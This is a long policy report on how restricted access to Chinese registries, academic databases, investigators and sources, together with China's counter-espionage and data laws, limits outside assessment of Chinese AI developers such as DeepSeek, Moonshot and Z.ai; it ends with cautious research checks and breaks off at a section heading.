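# Shrinking foreign access to Chinese data sources and on-the-ground reporting, and what it means for assessing Chinese AI developers

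## What outsiders try to learn about Chinese AI developers, and from which sources

Outside assessors are analysts, government officials, journalists, scholars and investors based outside mainland China who try to establish facts about a Chinese AI developer. They depend on a few channels: company databases, academic literature, government websites, hired investigators, resident journalists, meetings with researchers, and whatever the developers themselves publish. Most of these channels have narrowed since about 2020, and some have partly reopened. The historian Stefan Messingschlager, in China Observers' *When the Evidence Base on China Becomes a Policy Risk* (2026), calls the result "curated access". China still publishes many policy documents, statistics, tender notices and scholarly articles, but some items arrive late, are unavailable abroad, or carry a legal risk for whoever collects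 them.

### The developers and two state bodies

Six developers recur in foreign assessments. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and ByteDance are internet platforms that also train models. ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, reached 172 million monthly users in 2025, according to Caixin Global's *China's AI Titans Escalate Battle for Control of Digital Gateways* (2025). The other four are younger. Until June 2026, DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, got all its funding from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also started. It then closed its first round with outside investors at about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion), including 20 billion committed by Liang himself, according to Dina's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (2026). Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models and has Alibaba as a lead investor. Z.ai, long known as Zhipu, is a spin-off of Tsinghua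 University. Interconnects' *China's top 19 open model labs* profiles both. MiniMax, in Shanghai, earns most of its money from consumer apps.

These firms matter abroad because people there use their models. *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon 2026) described Chinese models as competitive with American ones on capability and far cheaper. *Red Lines*, a June 2026 risk assessment by the Washington think tank CNAS, counted at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems. These developers release them as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

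The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is one of two state bodies that shape what outsiders can find out. It regulates online content, data exports and cybersecurity reviews. It also licenses AI services for the domestic market and can order products withdrawn without going to court, as Stan (2026) explains in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*. *The increasing challenge of obtaining information from Xi's China* (2024), from the Berlin research institute MERICS, notes that the CAC is exempt from China's transparency rules because it counts as a Communist Party organ, and the rules cover only government organs. In September 2026 The Information, an American news site, reported that the CAC was questioning staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot over user data that may have reached Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot had commented.

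The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is China's civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence service. Assessors mostly notice it through its effect on the people they want to interview. In *What's lost when reporters leave China?* (Czin and Hass, 2026), Jane Perlez, a former Beijing bureau chief of The New York Times, describes an MSS man sitting in on a correspondent's interview with a musician. The ministry also has a part in AI policy. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (Asia Society, 2026) lists it and the CAC among the many Chinese bodies that a foreign government would have to take into account in any talks on AI safety.

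### Five questions

An assessment of a developer usually comes down to these:

1. Who owns it, and who funds it?
2. What ties does it have to the Chinese state?
3. Who works there?
4. What can it build, and with which chips?
5. What does it do about safety?

Chinese companies must file their shareholders with a public registry, but this reveals only part of the ownership of most of the start-ups, which began with two layers. A holding company, usually in the Cayman Islands, took in the foreign venture money and filed nothing in China. The Chinese operating company beneath it holds the licences, employs the staff and files with the registry. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a report by a firm that sells ownership data, traced the Chinese layer for five developers. The register of Moonshot's Beijing company lists thirteen direct shareholders, none of them a government body. WireScreen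 traced these shareholders back through funds and partnerships and found eighteen government bodies, from the national pension fund to a district office, with a combined stake of 18.1 percent. That figure is WireScreen's own calculation and appears in no filing, and a different rule for counting indirect stakes would give a different number.

A shareholding is also a poor measure of state ties. WireScreen put the state's share of DeepSeek at 0.28 percent in August 2026, but on the reported terms of the June round, it was the only outside stake with a vote. A developer can also be tied to the state through its customers. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) covers vacancies at the six developers named above and reports that Z.ai was hiring people to sell to government institutions and state-owned enterprises.

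The same job postings also give some information about staff and hardware. They show whom a company wants to hire, but not who already works there. ByteDance was recruiting engineers to tune Nvidia chips and, for another role, preferred people who knew the Chinese Ascend and Cambricon chips. So it uses Nvidia chips and is at least considering the Chinese ones, but the postings don't show how many of either it has. Wu and her co-authors also looked for evidence of whether developers rent computing power abroad, a known gap in American export controls, and found none either way.

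Safety is hard to assess mostly because developers publish little about it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined thirty AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Five came from companies incorporated in China, and the index found a documented safety framework for only one of them, though it notes that the other companies' compliance may not be public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found little third-party assessment of leading Chinese systems and could not determine whether the few existing efforts used any non-public information. A low safety score can therefore reflect bad practice or limited disclosure. Low scores are also not specific to Chinese developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave failing grades to DeepSeek, the American company xAI and the French company Mistral.

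### Who asks, and what a mistake costs

Officials who run export controls need to know who the end user of a chip is and which subsidiaries are behind a purchase order. Those who screen investments need to know who controls the buyer. Messingschlager worries that fragmentary evidence leaves real vulnerabilities unaddressed and casts suspicion on ordinary dealings. Tessa Baker of CSET, a Washington research centre that has studied the Chinese military's use of AI, warned in The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) that without Chinese data, people may overestimate China's technical advances on the basis of hearsay and anecdote. That would make policy more alarmist, while missing a hidden subsidiary would make it more complacent.

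The same two errors harm safety cooperation. A government may dismiss a developer it could usefully talk to if it assumes that a missing safety document means no safety work was done. It may also trust a developer too much if it assumes that signed commitments are being kept. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) found that no Chinese company had fulfilled the international safety commitments it signed in Seoul, though the article also called compliance elsewhere patchy.

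Companies that buy AI services want to know where their data goes. Anthropic alleged in September 2026 that Moonshot had forwarded customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, including almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day window. If that is right, some of Moonshot's customers were sending their text to an American company without knowing it. The allegation calls for caution because Anthropic competes with Moonshot, but Anthropic also held the server logs, which no outside investigator could have obtained. Investors risk legal trouble as well as financial loss. The US Defense Department added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026. Other American lists restrict exports or investment, and each list has its own legal effect.

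Intelligence analysts and university scholars ask the same questions but have different sources for answering them. *China's Thickening Information Fog* (2024) argues that the loss of open sources, normally the cheapest available, will affect even analysts in the American intelligence services. Scholars have no secret sources, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Clouded Vision* describes them as increasingly dependent on remote analysis and secondary material.

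### Which channel answers which question

In the table, "degraded" means that a channel still yields something, but less than it did, or at a higher price or risk.

| Channel | Questions it helps with | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Company databases (Qichacha, Tianyancha, Aiqicha, Wind) | Ownership, funding, state shareholders | Degraded, partly reopened |
| Stock-exchange filings | Ownership, funding, revenue | Open, for listed developers only |
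| Offshore registers and beneficial-ownership filings | Ultimate ownership | Closed |
| Chinese academic literature, chiefly the CNKI database | Staff, research, links to state institutes | Degraded, partly reopened |
| Government websites, court and procurement records | State ties, subsidies, disputes | Degraded |
| Hired investigators and expert networks | Ownership, reputation, staff | Degraded |
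| Resident foreign journalists | All five, especially state ties | Degraded |
| Meetings with researchers | Staff, capability, safety | Degraded |
| Developers' papers and job postings | Staff, capability, chips, safety | Open |
| Open-weight models | Capability, safety of the model itself | Open |

Company databases, commercial services that repackage registration records and add links between firms, can still reveal a lot even though access to them has worsened. In November 2026, DeepSeek had not said who was investing in its second funding round. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) identified investors from registration records on Qichacha, including two state telecoms companies, China Mobile and China Telecom. The investors' joint vehicle held 17.3 percent of DeepSeek. Anyone still relying on the 0.28 percent figure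 from August would have badly understated the state's presence.

Ultimate ownership is harder to trace. Chinese companies must now report their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately control them, but regulators don't publish those filings, according to QCC, Qichacha's international arm, which sells reconstructions of the missing ownership links. Ownership held through Cayman Islands companies generally becomes public only when a company sells shares on an exchange, as MiniMax did in Hong Kong in January 2026. Z.ai, which is incorporated in China, listed there a day earlier, and its prospectus lists shareholdings that WireScreen would otherwise have had to piece together.

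Outsiders can learn some things in person. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, describes what three Asia Society contributors saw at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. At the same event, Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, launched a new version of its platform for monitoring the risks of frontier models. Concordia's English-language newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, is one of the easier ways for people who don't read Chinese to learn about the subject.

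In the table, the sources rated open mostly cover capability, and the one rated closed covers ownership. An outsider in late 2026 can learn a good deal about what a Chinese model does but much less about who is behind the company that made it. This is partly because developers want customers abroad and publish material to attract them. It also reflects what officials prefer to show. Perlez told Czin and Hass that tours of plants making products such as robots and batteries are not that hard to get, and she calls this the "shiny bauble beat". An open rating can also change. Messingschlager (2026), in a journal article on European China studies, argues that Chinese authorities increasingly treat access as a permission they can withdraw.

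### Four ways to lose access

When a source stops providing information, the remedy depends on why. We distinguish four cases, which we call withheld, blocked, risky and silent.

A record is *withheld* when its publisher stops releasing it or officials take it down. Chinese citizens lose access along with foreigners, so a different internet connection won't restore it. MERICS used gaps in the serial numbers of State Council documents to calculate that the published share fell from 88 percent in 2015 to 68 percent in 2022. Disclosure was worse for technology policy than for matters of daily life. The Ministry of Science and Technology never released its five-year plan for science and innovation, due in 2022, which would have been useful for assessing AI developers. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, adds in *How China Is Turning Data into Capital*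 (2026) that the authorities also banned some private estimates of the economy, so substitutes can disappear along with the official data.

A record is *blocked* when people can open it in China but not abroad. One method is geo-blocking, where a website refuses users whose internet addresses are in certain places. Another is real-name registration, as on Qichacha's domestic site, which accepts only Chinese telephone numbers. A large company can often reach blocked records through a Chinese subsidiary or partner, but a small university usually cannot.

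*Risky* records can be obtained, but collecting them may bring trouble, especially for staff or relatives in China. China's counter-espionage law, revised in 2023, covers documents and data related to national security but does not define "national security". Victor Shih of the University of California San Diego told The China Project that even publicly available information could now count as a violation. Researchers have used virtual private networks to appear to be in China, or bought files from sellers on the shopping site Taobao. MERICS thinks the revised law is aimed at this sort of workaround.

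Last, a channel goes *silent* when the people who know are unwilling to speak or not allowed to. Exit controls now keep some senior AI engineers from travelling abroad, where they might have met foreign colleagues. A host can also block access. Perlez described a trip on which the investor Kai-Fu Lee brought a group of visitors to China but kept two of them, whom he regarded as journalists, out of a meeting with an Alibaba executive.

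Blocked and broken websites can look the same from abroad, and an assessor who treats every dead link as concealment will usually be wrong. MERICS tried 517 Chinese government websites from several countries and could open 74 percent on average. Only 3 percent blocked foreign visitors outright. Another 10 percent were faulty, many of them also down inside China, and 13 percent failed for other technical reasons, some of which may have been deliberate slowing of traffic.

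Chinese officials have given several reasons for the restrictions. The CAC justified its review of CNKI by citing the personal information and important industry data in the database, according to Ithaka S+R's *Reflecting on Restricted Access to a Chinese Research Lifeline*. The CAC also says it approved more than 90 percent of data exports in 2024 and stopped the rest as unnecessary or insecure, according to Chik's *China approved more than 90 per cent of overseas data transfers*. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) quotes the state-run China Daily, which cited national "sovereignty, security and development interests" for the new exit rules. Some of these reasons would be familiar to a European privacy regulator. The Wall Street Journal reported a less public reason in 2023, which was that work by CSET and CNAS on sensitive topics, built on open Chinese sources, had helped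 persuade Beijing to close some of those sources.

### Timeline

- **2020:** The United States forces out many Chinese journalists, and China expels American correspondents in return.
- **2021:** The CAC steps up enforcement of real-name registration.
- **2021:** China's Supreme People's Court begins to publish fewer judgments.
- **September 2022:** The CAC starts to review large exports of data.
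- **March 2023:** Officials detain five Beijing employees of Mintz Group, an American due-diligence firm.
- **April 2023:** CNKI cuts foreign subscribers off from theses, conference papers and statistical yearbooks.
- **April 2023:** Qichacha begins to demand a Chinese telephone number.
- **May 2023:** Wind has closed part of its data to offshore users, according to Reuters' *Chinese data provider tightens some information access for offshore users*.
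- **July 2023:** The revised counter-espionage law takes effect.
- **August 2023:** The statistics bureau suspends youth unemployment figures; it later resumes them without students.
- **October 2023 (reversal):** The expert network Capvision passes security checks, as reported in The Star's *Capvision Pro 'passes' China's national security checks* (2023).
- **November 2023 (reversal):** The CAC clears Qichacha to open an overseas platform, according to SCMP.
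- **March 2024 (reversal):** The CAC eases its rules on data exports, which Mondaq (2024) summarises.
- **January 2026 (new source):** Z.ai and MiniMax list in Hong Kong.
- **May 2026:** Bloomberg reports curbs on foreign travel by leading AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek.
- **By September 2026:** China expels Vivian Wang of The New York Times.
- **15 September 2026:** New exit rules covering national and industrial security come into force, as reported in ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026).
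- **November 2026:** Registration records reveal DeepSeek's new investors before the company does.

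## Legal risk: the counter-espionage law and the raids on research firms

Some records about Chinese AI developers are available but risky to collect, and the risk depends largely on who collects them. A researcher in London can read DeepSeek's papers and run its open-weight models on a rented server without involving anyone in China. Paying a former DeepSeek engineer in Hangzhou for an hour's talk about chips, however, exposes the engineer to several laws, even if neither person knows it. These are mainly the Counter-Espionage Law, the State Secrets Law and the rules on data exports. The fine against Mintz Group came under a less well-known set of rules on surveys for foreign clients.

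### What counts as espionage

China's legislature passed the Counter-Espionage Law in 2014 and revised it on 26 April 2023, effective 1 July. The official English text, the National People's Congress' *Counterespionage Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2023), lists six kinds of espionage in Article 4. Several involve working with a foreign spy agency, but Article 4(3) does not. It counts it as espionage when any overseas institution, organisation or individual, anyone they instigate or fund, or anyone in China who colludes with them steals, spies out, buys or illegally provides state secrets or intelligence. The 2023 revision extended this provision to other documents, data and objects "related to national security or interests".

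The law does not define "national security", so its scope depends mostly on the acts it lists, such as stealing, spying out and purchasing. A spreadsheet that an employee copies from an internal server is easy to describe as stolen or spied out, but a shareholder list that anyone can open on a public registry is not. Interviews fall in between, because the Chinese word translated as "spying out", *citan*, can cover discreet questioning. Paying for material increases the risk. The official English translation puts "illegally" before "purchasing", but in the Chinese original it qualifies only "providing", so buying such material can count as espionage even if no other rule forbids the sale.

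The penalties in the law itself are fairly small. For espionage that falls short of a crime, the National People's Congress text allows up to 15 days' detention and a fine of up to 50,000 yuan (about $7,000) for an individual, or 500,000 yuan for an organisation, with higher fines for larger gains. Anyone who knowingly helps faces the same penalties.

Long prison terms come from the Criminal Law. Its Article 111 punishes people who steal, spy out, buy or illegally provide state secrets or intelligence for anyone abroad, normally with five to ten years. Article 111 doesn't mention the "other" documents and data that the legislature added in 2023, so on paper they should lead only to the smaller penalties unless a spy agency is involved. However, Jeremy Daum, who studies Chinese law at Yale's Paul Tsai China Center, pointed out in The China Project's *Should you be frightened by China’s revision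 to the anti-espionage law?* (2023) that the Supreme People's Court already defined "intelligence" very loosely, as matters of state security and interests that are not yet public or should not be. A developer's unpublished chip count could fit that definition if officials decided it affected security.

### Searches, questioning and exit bans

With approval from the head of a city-level state security office, officers may inspect the phones, computers and software of any "relevant" person or organisation, and may read and take documents and data. The owner does not have to be a suspect. Officers may search a person or premises only if they suspect a link to espionage. Anyone they question in an espionage investigation must answer truthfully and may not refuse. Officers could therefore identify a researcher's sources from interview notes on a laptop in a Beijing office.

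Article 33 contains two separate exit-ban powers, which press accounts often confuse. The MSS may stop a Chinese citizen from leaving if it thinks that person might harm national security once abroad. A provincial state security office may stop anyone, Chinese or foreign, whom it suspects of espionage. Only the second power applies to foreigners. The MSS can also refuse foreigners entry, or deport them and ban them from returning for ten years, and its decision is final.

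Other articles require citizens to report espionage they discover and to keep secret what they learn about counter-espionage work. An assessor's contact may therefore not be free to say that officers have questioned them. Article 55 offers lighter punishment, or none, to people who turn themselves in, which gives a nervous source a good reason to report a foreign client.

### State secrets and data exports

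The legislature revised the State Secrets Law in February 2024, effective 1 May. The revision added a category of "work secrets", meaning information that state bodies produce or learn in their work that is not a state secret but could do harm if leaked. An AI developer's government customers may hold many of these. Markings also do not reliably show what the law protects, because Article 38 of the Counter-Espionage Law lets secrecy officials decide during an investigation whether something was a state secret or intelligence, possibly years after the conversation in question.

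The 2024 revision also requires state bodies to guard data that becomes secret when combined. The MSS gave the public a similar warning in June 2026, saying that scattered, publicly available details from military and technology exhibitions can reveal core secrets when systematically collected and analyzed, according to Global Times' *Foreign espionage agencies recruit individuals in China through paid photography* (2026). This is awkward for assessors, who mostly work by combining scattered public facts.

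Data-export rules apply even to harmless information. Since September 2022, companies in China have needed a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before sending "important data" abroad, meaning data that could endanger national security, the economy or public safety if it leaked. They also needed one if, since the start of the previous year, they had exported personal information on 100,000 people, or sensitive information such as bank or medical details on 10,000.

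The CAC relaxed its data-export rules in March 2024. Companies no longer have to treat data as "important" unless the authorities have told them, or announced publicly, that it is. Companies that don't operate critical infrastructure can export ordinary personal data on fewer than 100,000 people a year without any filing, and they need a full assessment once the total reaches a million. Sensitive personal data still needs at least a standard contract or a certificate, however few people it covers, though there are exemptions.

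An assessor who commissions a few interviews will never come close to these numbers, though an investor buying a Chinese company might. *China M&A Data Compliance* (2026), Arendse Huld's guide for investors in China Briefing, treats data rules as a problem both during due diligence and after the purchase. Smaller projects can run into other laws. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 also applies to people abroad who analyse the behaviour of individuals in China, and building a database of a developer's researchers from their CVs may well count as such analysis. The Data Security Law of the same year forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without approval, and Chinese companies will probably cite it to export-control investigators.

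### Did the 2023 revision make research more dangerous?

The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center warned in a bulletin, NCSC (2023), that ambiguities in China's revised counter-espionage law meant any document or data could be considered relevant to national security, and it named journalists, academics and researchers among those at risk. Quartz wrote that the revision "vastly expands" the definition of espionage. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *China’s New ‘Anti-Espionage Law’ Raises Complex Compliance Issues for Multinational Corporations* (2023), told clients that the revision widened the scope of espionage and gave security agencies extensive powers to investigate.

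Daum disagreed about how much had changed. In a post quoted by Quartz, he called the law as "bad as it ever was". He told The China Project that state security forces already had enormous discretion, and that the revision "doubled down on that, rather than fixing the problem". SHRM, an American association for personnel managers, reported his view that the amendments mostly codified expansions already practised under other rules. Two more law firms partly support him. A&O Shearman described the revision as gathering scattered counter-espionage rules under one heading, and Hogan Lovells noted that other Chinese laws already contained most of the newly listed powers.

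The dates support Daum's view. Police raided Mintz in March 2023 and visited Bain in April, before the legislature adopted the revision, and they raided Capvision before the revision took effect in July. Mintz paid a fine for projects that began in 2019. An assessor who assumes that ordinary research became dangerous only in July 2023 will wrongly conclude that older methods were safe at the time.

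But Daum was closer to the pessimists on whether the law would frighten people. He told AFP, in a report carried by Hong Kong Free Press (2023), that the vague definitions would probably have a "chilling effect" on Chinese citizens who have contact with foreigners. If he is right, the revision harmed research mainly by making people in China less willing to talk, and arrest counts would miss most of that harm.

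### The Chinese government's case

Chinese officials present all this as ordinary law enforcement against a real threat. Asked about Capvision, foreign ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin said the action would promote "healthy development of the industry" and safeguard national security, according to RTHK (2023), Hong Kong's public broadcaster. State television accused certain Western countries of stealing military and economic secrets to contain China. A year after the revision took effect, *Numerous espionage activities thwarted since Counter-Espionage Law revision* (Liu, 2024), an article in the state-run Global Times, cited a case involving Britain's MI6 as proof that China had needed it. Officials can also point to safeguards in the law. Officers must show identification, work in pairs and not abuse their powers. People can ask for a hearing before a penalty and appeal afterwards.

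American officials have made this argument easier to make. Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, described Chinese firms in artificial intelligence, semiconductors and biotechnology as legitimate targets for espionage. China's commerce ministry replied that it had "ample means" to respond and named the Counter-Espionage Law among them. A Chinese engineer who gets an unexpected message from an American asking about training clusters now has some reason to wonder whether the sender works for U.S. intelligence.

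Safeguards such as the right of appeal are weaker than they look on paper, because they are of little use to a suspect who can't reach a lawyer. Cohen, an American scholar of Chinese law, wrote before the revision passed that investigators may hold a suspect incommunicado for six months before ordinary criminal procedure begins, and that espionage cases then deny basic due process.

### Mintz and Bain: a survey fine and a visit without charges

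Mintz Group, a New York due diligence firm, checks the ownership, record and risks of firms and people before clients deal with them. In March 2023, Chinese authorities raided its Beijing office, detained all five local staff and closed the office. Smith (2023) reported in *Chinese Raid of U.S. Firm Raises Concerns* that Mintz could not contact the detained staff. Days later, a foreign ministry spokesperson said the firm was suspected of "illegal business operations" (CNN, 2023).

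The only detailed accusation came from the Beijing statistics bureau. In notices dated July 2023, it found that Mintz had carried out 37 "foreign-related statistical investigations" without approval between March 2019 and July 2022. The bureau confiscated 5.34 million yuan of income and fined the firm the same amount, about $1.5 million in total (Insurance Journal, *China Fines US Firm Mintz $1.5M for ‘Unapproved’ Work*, 2023). Carrying out such investigations without approval is an administrative offence, and the bureau did not accuse Mintz of espionage in the notices.

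The offence is easier to commit than its name suggests, because rules from 2004 cover any market or social survey that foreigners commission, fund or receive the results of. These surveys must go through a licensed Chinese organisation, and each social survey also needs its own approval. An NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2025) noted that outsiders do not know which statistics Mintz gathered. If the confiscated income was all the fees for the 37 projects, the average fee was about 144,000 yuan ($20,000). That looks more like the price of a background check than of a large survey, though the bureau published too little to be sure.

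On 25 March 2025, Wong (2025) reported in *China frees Mintz employees as it woos top global companies* that all five employees were free. Mintz didn't say when the authorities had released them, and never publicly established whether the detentions were related to the surveys. The announcement came as Chinese leaders were courting foreign executives at a forum in Beijing, after foreign investment had fallen to its lowest level in over three decades. Mintz has since closed its operations in Beijing and Hong Kong. Global Times defended the fine in *China’s penalties on Mintz Group in accordance with laws, regulations*, arguing that foreign companies must obey Chinese law like anyone else.

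Police made a surprise visit to the Shanghai office of Bain & Company, an American management consultancy, in April 2023, questioning staff and taking phones and computers but detaining no one, according to a Financial Times account cited in CBS News' *Authorities in China question staff at U.S. consulting firm Bain & Company*. Bain confirmed only the questioning. The authorities announced no charge, so the case shows little beyond police interest in consultants.

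### Capvision: paid experts and state secrets

Capvision is an expert network, a firm that sells clients paid conversations with people who know an industry from inside. On 8 May 2023 state television devoted a prime-time programme to raids on its offices in several cities. The East is Read's *China publicizes State Security investigation into consulting firm Capvision* translated the programme in full. Capvision had over 300,000 experts in its network, and interviews, mostly by telephone, made up 80 percent of its business. Clients submitted an outline of questions, the legal department was supposed to reject sensitive questions, and staff then found an expert for the client to approve. One employee said on camera that project managers usually made the legal judgment themselves.

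The programme's main example was a senior researcher at a state-owned company, surnamed Han, whose job gave him access to secrets. When a client asked about a product's costs and profit margins, he refused to answer because they were trade secrets. Capvision rang back and offered to double his fee. Over several years he did more than a hundred consultations, over 60 percent of them for overseas clients, although he had told the firm he wouldn't work for foreigners. A court sentenced him to six years in prison for stealing, spying out and illegally providing state secrets and intelligence to foreign entities.

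Police said in the broadcast that Han had downloaded nearly 5,000 files from his employer's network, and that secrecy officials counted three state secrets, 13 pieces of intelligence and 18 commercial secrets among what he stole and supplied. Asia Times reported that he had allegedly sold 5,000 confidential documents, which is more than the broadcast supports. The broadcast's account comes entirely from the police and from a convicted man speaking on state television, so it deserves caution. Even so, a researcher who downloads classified files for foreigners who pay for them would be in legal trouble in most countries.

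State television accused Capvision of helping overseas clients obtain secrets, and said the firm had received more than $70 million from over a hundred foreign companies between 2017 and 2020. The authorities ordered "rectification" but did not announce a criminal conviction of the firm. In October 2023 Capvision said that regulators considered the rectification complete, according to Reuters' *Chinese government says consulting firm Capvision's 'rectification' complete* (2023). The firm stayed in business and promised to take the lead in defending security in its industry. Statistical and espionage cases can also overlap, as when state security officers, market regulators and Suzhou's statistics bureau jointly raided Capvision's branch in the city.

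### Cases since 2024

More recent public cases mostly concern individuals. In July 2025 a Beijing court sentenced a Japanese employee of the drugmaker Astellas to three and a half years for espionage, more than two years after police arrested him as he was about to fly home. Outsiders still know little about what he did.

The case of Youlin Chen worries scholars more. Chen, a China-born American seismologist, has published work on detecting North Korean nuclear tests. He had been in custody for nearly two years when his case became public in July 2026, according to AsiaOne's *China detains US seismologist who has studied North Korean nuclear tests* (2026), and he faces trial on spying charges. The Pioneer's *China detains US Seismologist on espionage charges over nuclear test research* (2026) adds that he worked with Chinese academics, used publicly available data and had American clearance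 to publish. Interrogators repeatedly asked him about this research. The account comes from his wife and US officials, and China says it is handling the case according to law. If the account is accurate, using public data does not protect a researcher whose subject is sensitive and whose work the US government funds.

Two foreigners came under investigation in June 2026. CBS News' *China arrests U.S. researcher on suspicion of "espionage and endangering national security"* identified one as Min Zin, an American who founded a think tank on Myanmar. The other is a Czech citizen, and AsiaOne's *Czech citizen detained in China faces espionage investigation* (2026) reported that case alongside the spying accusations Beijing and Prague have made against each other. Neither case concerns AI, and the authorities have published too little about either to show which activity they consider illegal.

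For AI assessors, the MSS's warnings are more informative. The June 2026 notice on exhibitions described foreign agencies that hire people online to attend technology shows, take photographs and send them abroad. Paying a Shanghai student to photograph server racks at an AI conference, as a think tank might, looks much the same. Later that month the ministry published the story of a defence researcher surnamed Zhang, retold in Global Times' *Defense industry employee spared from prosecution* (2026). While he was a postdoctoral researcher abroad, Zhang became a paid adviser to a supposed investment consultancy because its questions stayed within his academic field. He later reported himself, and the authorities did not punish him. The ministry clearly wants others in his position to report themselves too.

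Supply chain regulations that China's government issued in April 2026 may also affect anyone who traces where a developer's chips come from. In *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*, the law firm Zhong Lun interprets the regulations as moving supply chains from economic policy into national security. *China’s New Supply Chain Security Regulations* (Huld, 2026) reports concern among foreign companies that the regulations could entangle those who conduct investigations.

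### What the firms supplied, and what clients buy now

A company database can show that a firm exists and who its registered shareholders are. Investigators used to go further: they could visit the registered address to see whether anyone worked there, ask former colleagues whether a founder's stated career was true, or interview suppliers and customers about who made the decisions. Expert networks sold hour-long conversations with people who had worked in the industry. Inquiries like these could reveal whether an AI developer's data centre was running or half empty, or why a research team had left, which public records seldom show.

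After the raids, CICC Capital, part of a Chinese investment bank, stopped using Capvision, according to a Reuters report cited by Asia Times. Inex One's *Capvision and expert network compliance* reported that other clients paused their work with Capvision or moved to rivals, and that research volumes in China fell overall. GLG, a Western expert network, cut its local team, and its competitors AlphaSights and Third Bridge hired fewer people there. Inex One sells compliance software to clients of expert networks, so it benefits when they worry about legal risk, but its account matches what clients did elsewhere.

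The work is still legal. A law firm wrote in an article published by Mondaq that the revision does not bar foreign investors from consulting in China, although it signals a growing risk. Clients now tend to buy desk research on registry records, ownership reconstructions from firms such as WireScreen, interviews with people who have left China, and expert calls with more legal screening. Most of these can answer questions about ownership, but they are much worse at showing whether the people and machines listed on paper exist, and none fully replaces a visit.

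SHRM reported that in 2023 Eric Zheng, president of the American Chamber of Commerce in Shanghai, asked the authorities to clarify where companies may and may not conduct due diligence. The Counter-Espionage Law does not list these areas. This vagueness suits security agencies because careful people avoid even research that may be legal.

### Why local staff and sources carry most of the risk

The five people the authorities detained at Mintz were all Chinese, as were Han and Lei. State television also showed Lei, a former defence-industry researcher who had answered a client's questions about stocks of a military aircraft during a phone call. Capvision had moved that call off its own telephone platform at the client's request. The programme did not name the clients in either case.

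Capvision's contracts increased the legal risk to its experts. Every expert signed a clause accepting the duty of confidentiality and the legal consequences of breaking it, but the firm withheld clients' identities, so experts were liable for passing on information without knowing which client would receive it. Article 4(3) of the counter-espionage law also covers anyone funded by an overseas person, so the law may treat a freelance researcher in Beijing as a principal and not just a helper.

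Foreign employers can do little once an investigation starts, and may not be able to reach their staff, as Mintz found. Local employees may also come under pressure to inform on their employer. Reuters' *US intelligence officials issue fresh warnings over risks of doing business* covers a US bulletin which warned that Chinese law could compel them to assist intelligence work. Expecting them to resist is unfair, and it is safer to make sure they hold nothing that could harm someone else. Chinese citizens cannot escape with deportation, as a foreigner might, and their relatives, careers and pensions are within reach of the same authorities.

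### Checks before collecting anything

The steps below use one example, an assessor who wants to know how many advanced chips a developer runs. A lawyer qualified in China should settle the legal points in steps 3 to 5.

1. **Look outside China first.** The developer's papers may state the hardware it used for training, and an exchange filing may give its spending on computing. If these answer the question well enough, stop there.

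2. **Judge the subject by how a security officer would see it.** A published training cost is commercial information. A chip count becomes more sensitive if the chips arrived in breach of American export controls, or if the developer serves the military. Unpublished government contracts and defence laboratories belong in the same group.

3. **Check how the record would reach you.** Opening a page that serves foreign visitors is the safest case. A borrowed login, a disguised location or a file from an online reseller each adds a possible offence, often by the person in China who supplied it.

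4. **Ask whether the work counts as a survey.** Putting the same questions to thirty data-centre managers may need a licensed Chinese partner and perhaps official approval, even if every question is dull.

5. **Check what data would leave China.** Staff lists and customer records may need a contract or a filing. If the result might go to a foreign court or enforcement agency, a Chinese company may be unable to help at all.

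6. **List everyone in China whom the project touches.** This includes co-authors, translators, drivers and relatives of staff abroad. Ask of each person what an officer would find on their phone. Then remove anyone whom the project can do without.

7. **Tell the source who is asking, who is paying and where the answer will go.** Han never got this information. An assessor whose client won't allow it shouldn't make the call.

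8. **Keep names apart from notes, and both outside China.** Travellers should carry neither. Leave out of the published report any detail that only one or two people could have known, since removing a name protects nobody if the fact itself identifies them.

An assessor should end an inquiry at once if a source hesitates, says that something is internal or classified, or offers documents that nobody requested. The assessor should never respond to a refusal by offering more money, as Capvision did. A contact who suddenly goes quiet may have been visited by the police and be obliged not to mention it, so the assessor should leave them alone and not ask a mutual friend to find out why. If the only remaining way to count the chips is to ask someone who works beside them, the assessor should instead publish a range and explain why it is wide.

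## Looking up companies: Wind, Qichacha and the corporate registries

An AI developer's ownership is easier to research than its chips. Every company in mainland China must register with the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) or a local office, and much of what it files is public. Until 2022, outside assessors could read these filings through Wind, a financial data terminal made in Shanghai, or through the company databases Qichacha, Tianyancha and Aiqicha. American government reports also relied on these services. The China Project pointed out that a congressional commission had cited Qichacha in a report on China's space capabilities, and that foreign readers could no longer easily check the citation after the site closed to them.

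### What a registration record shows

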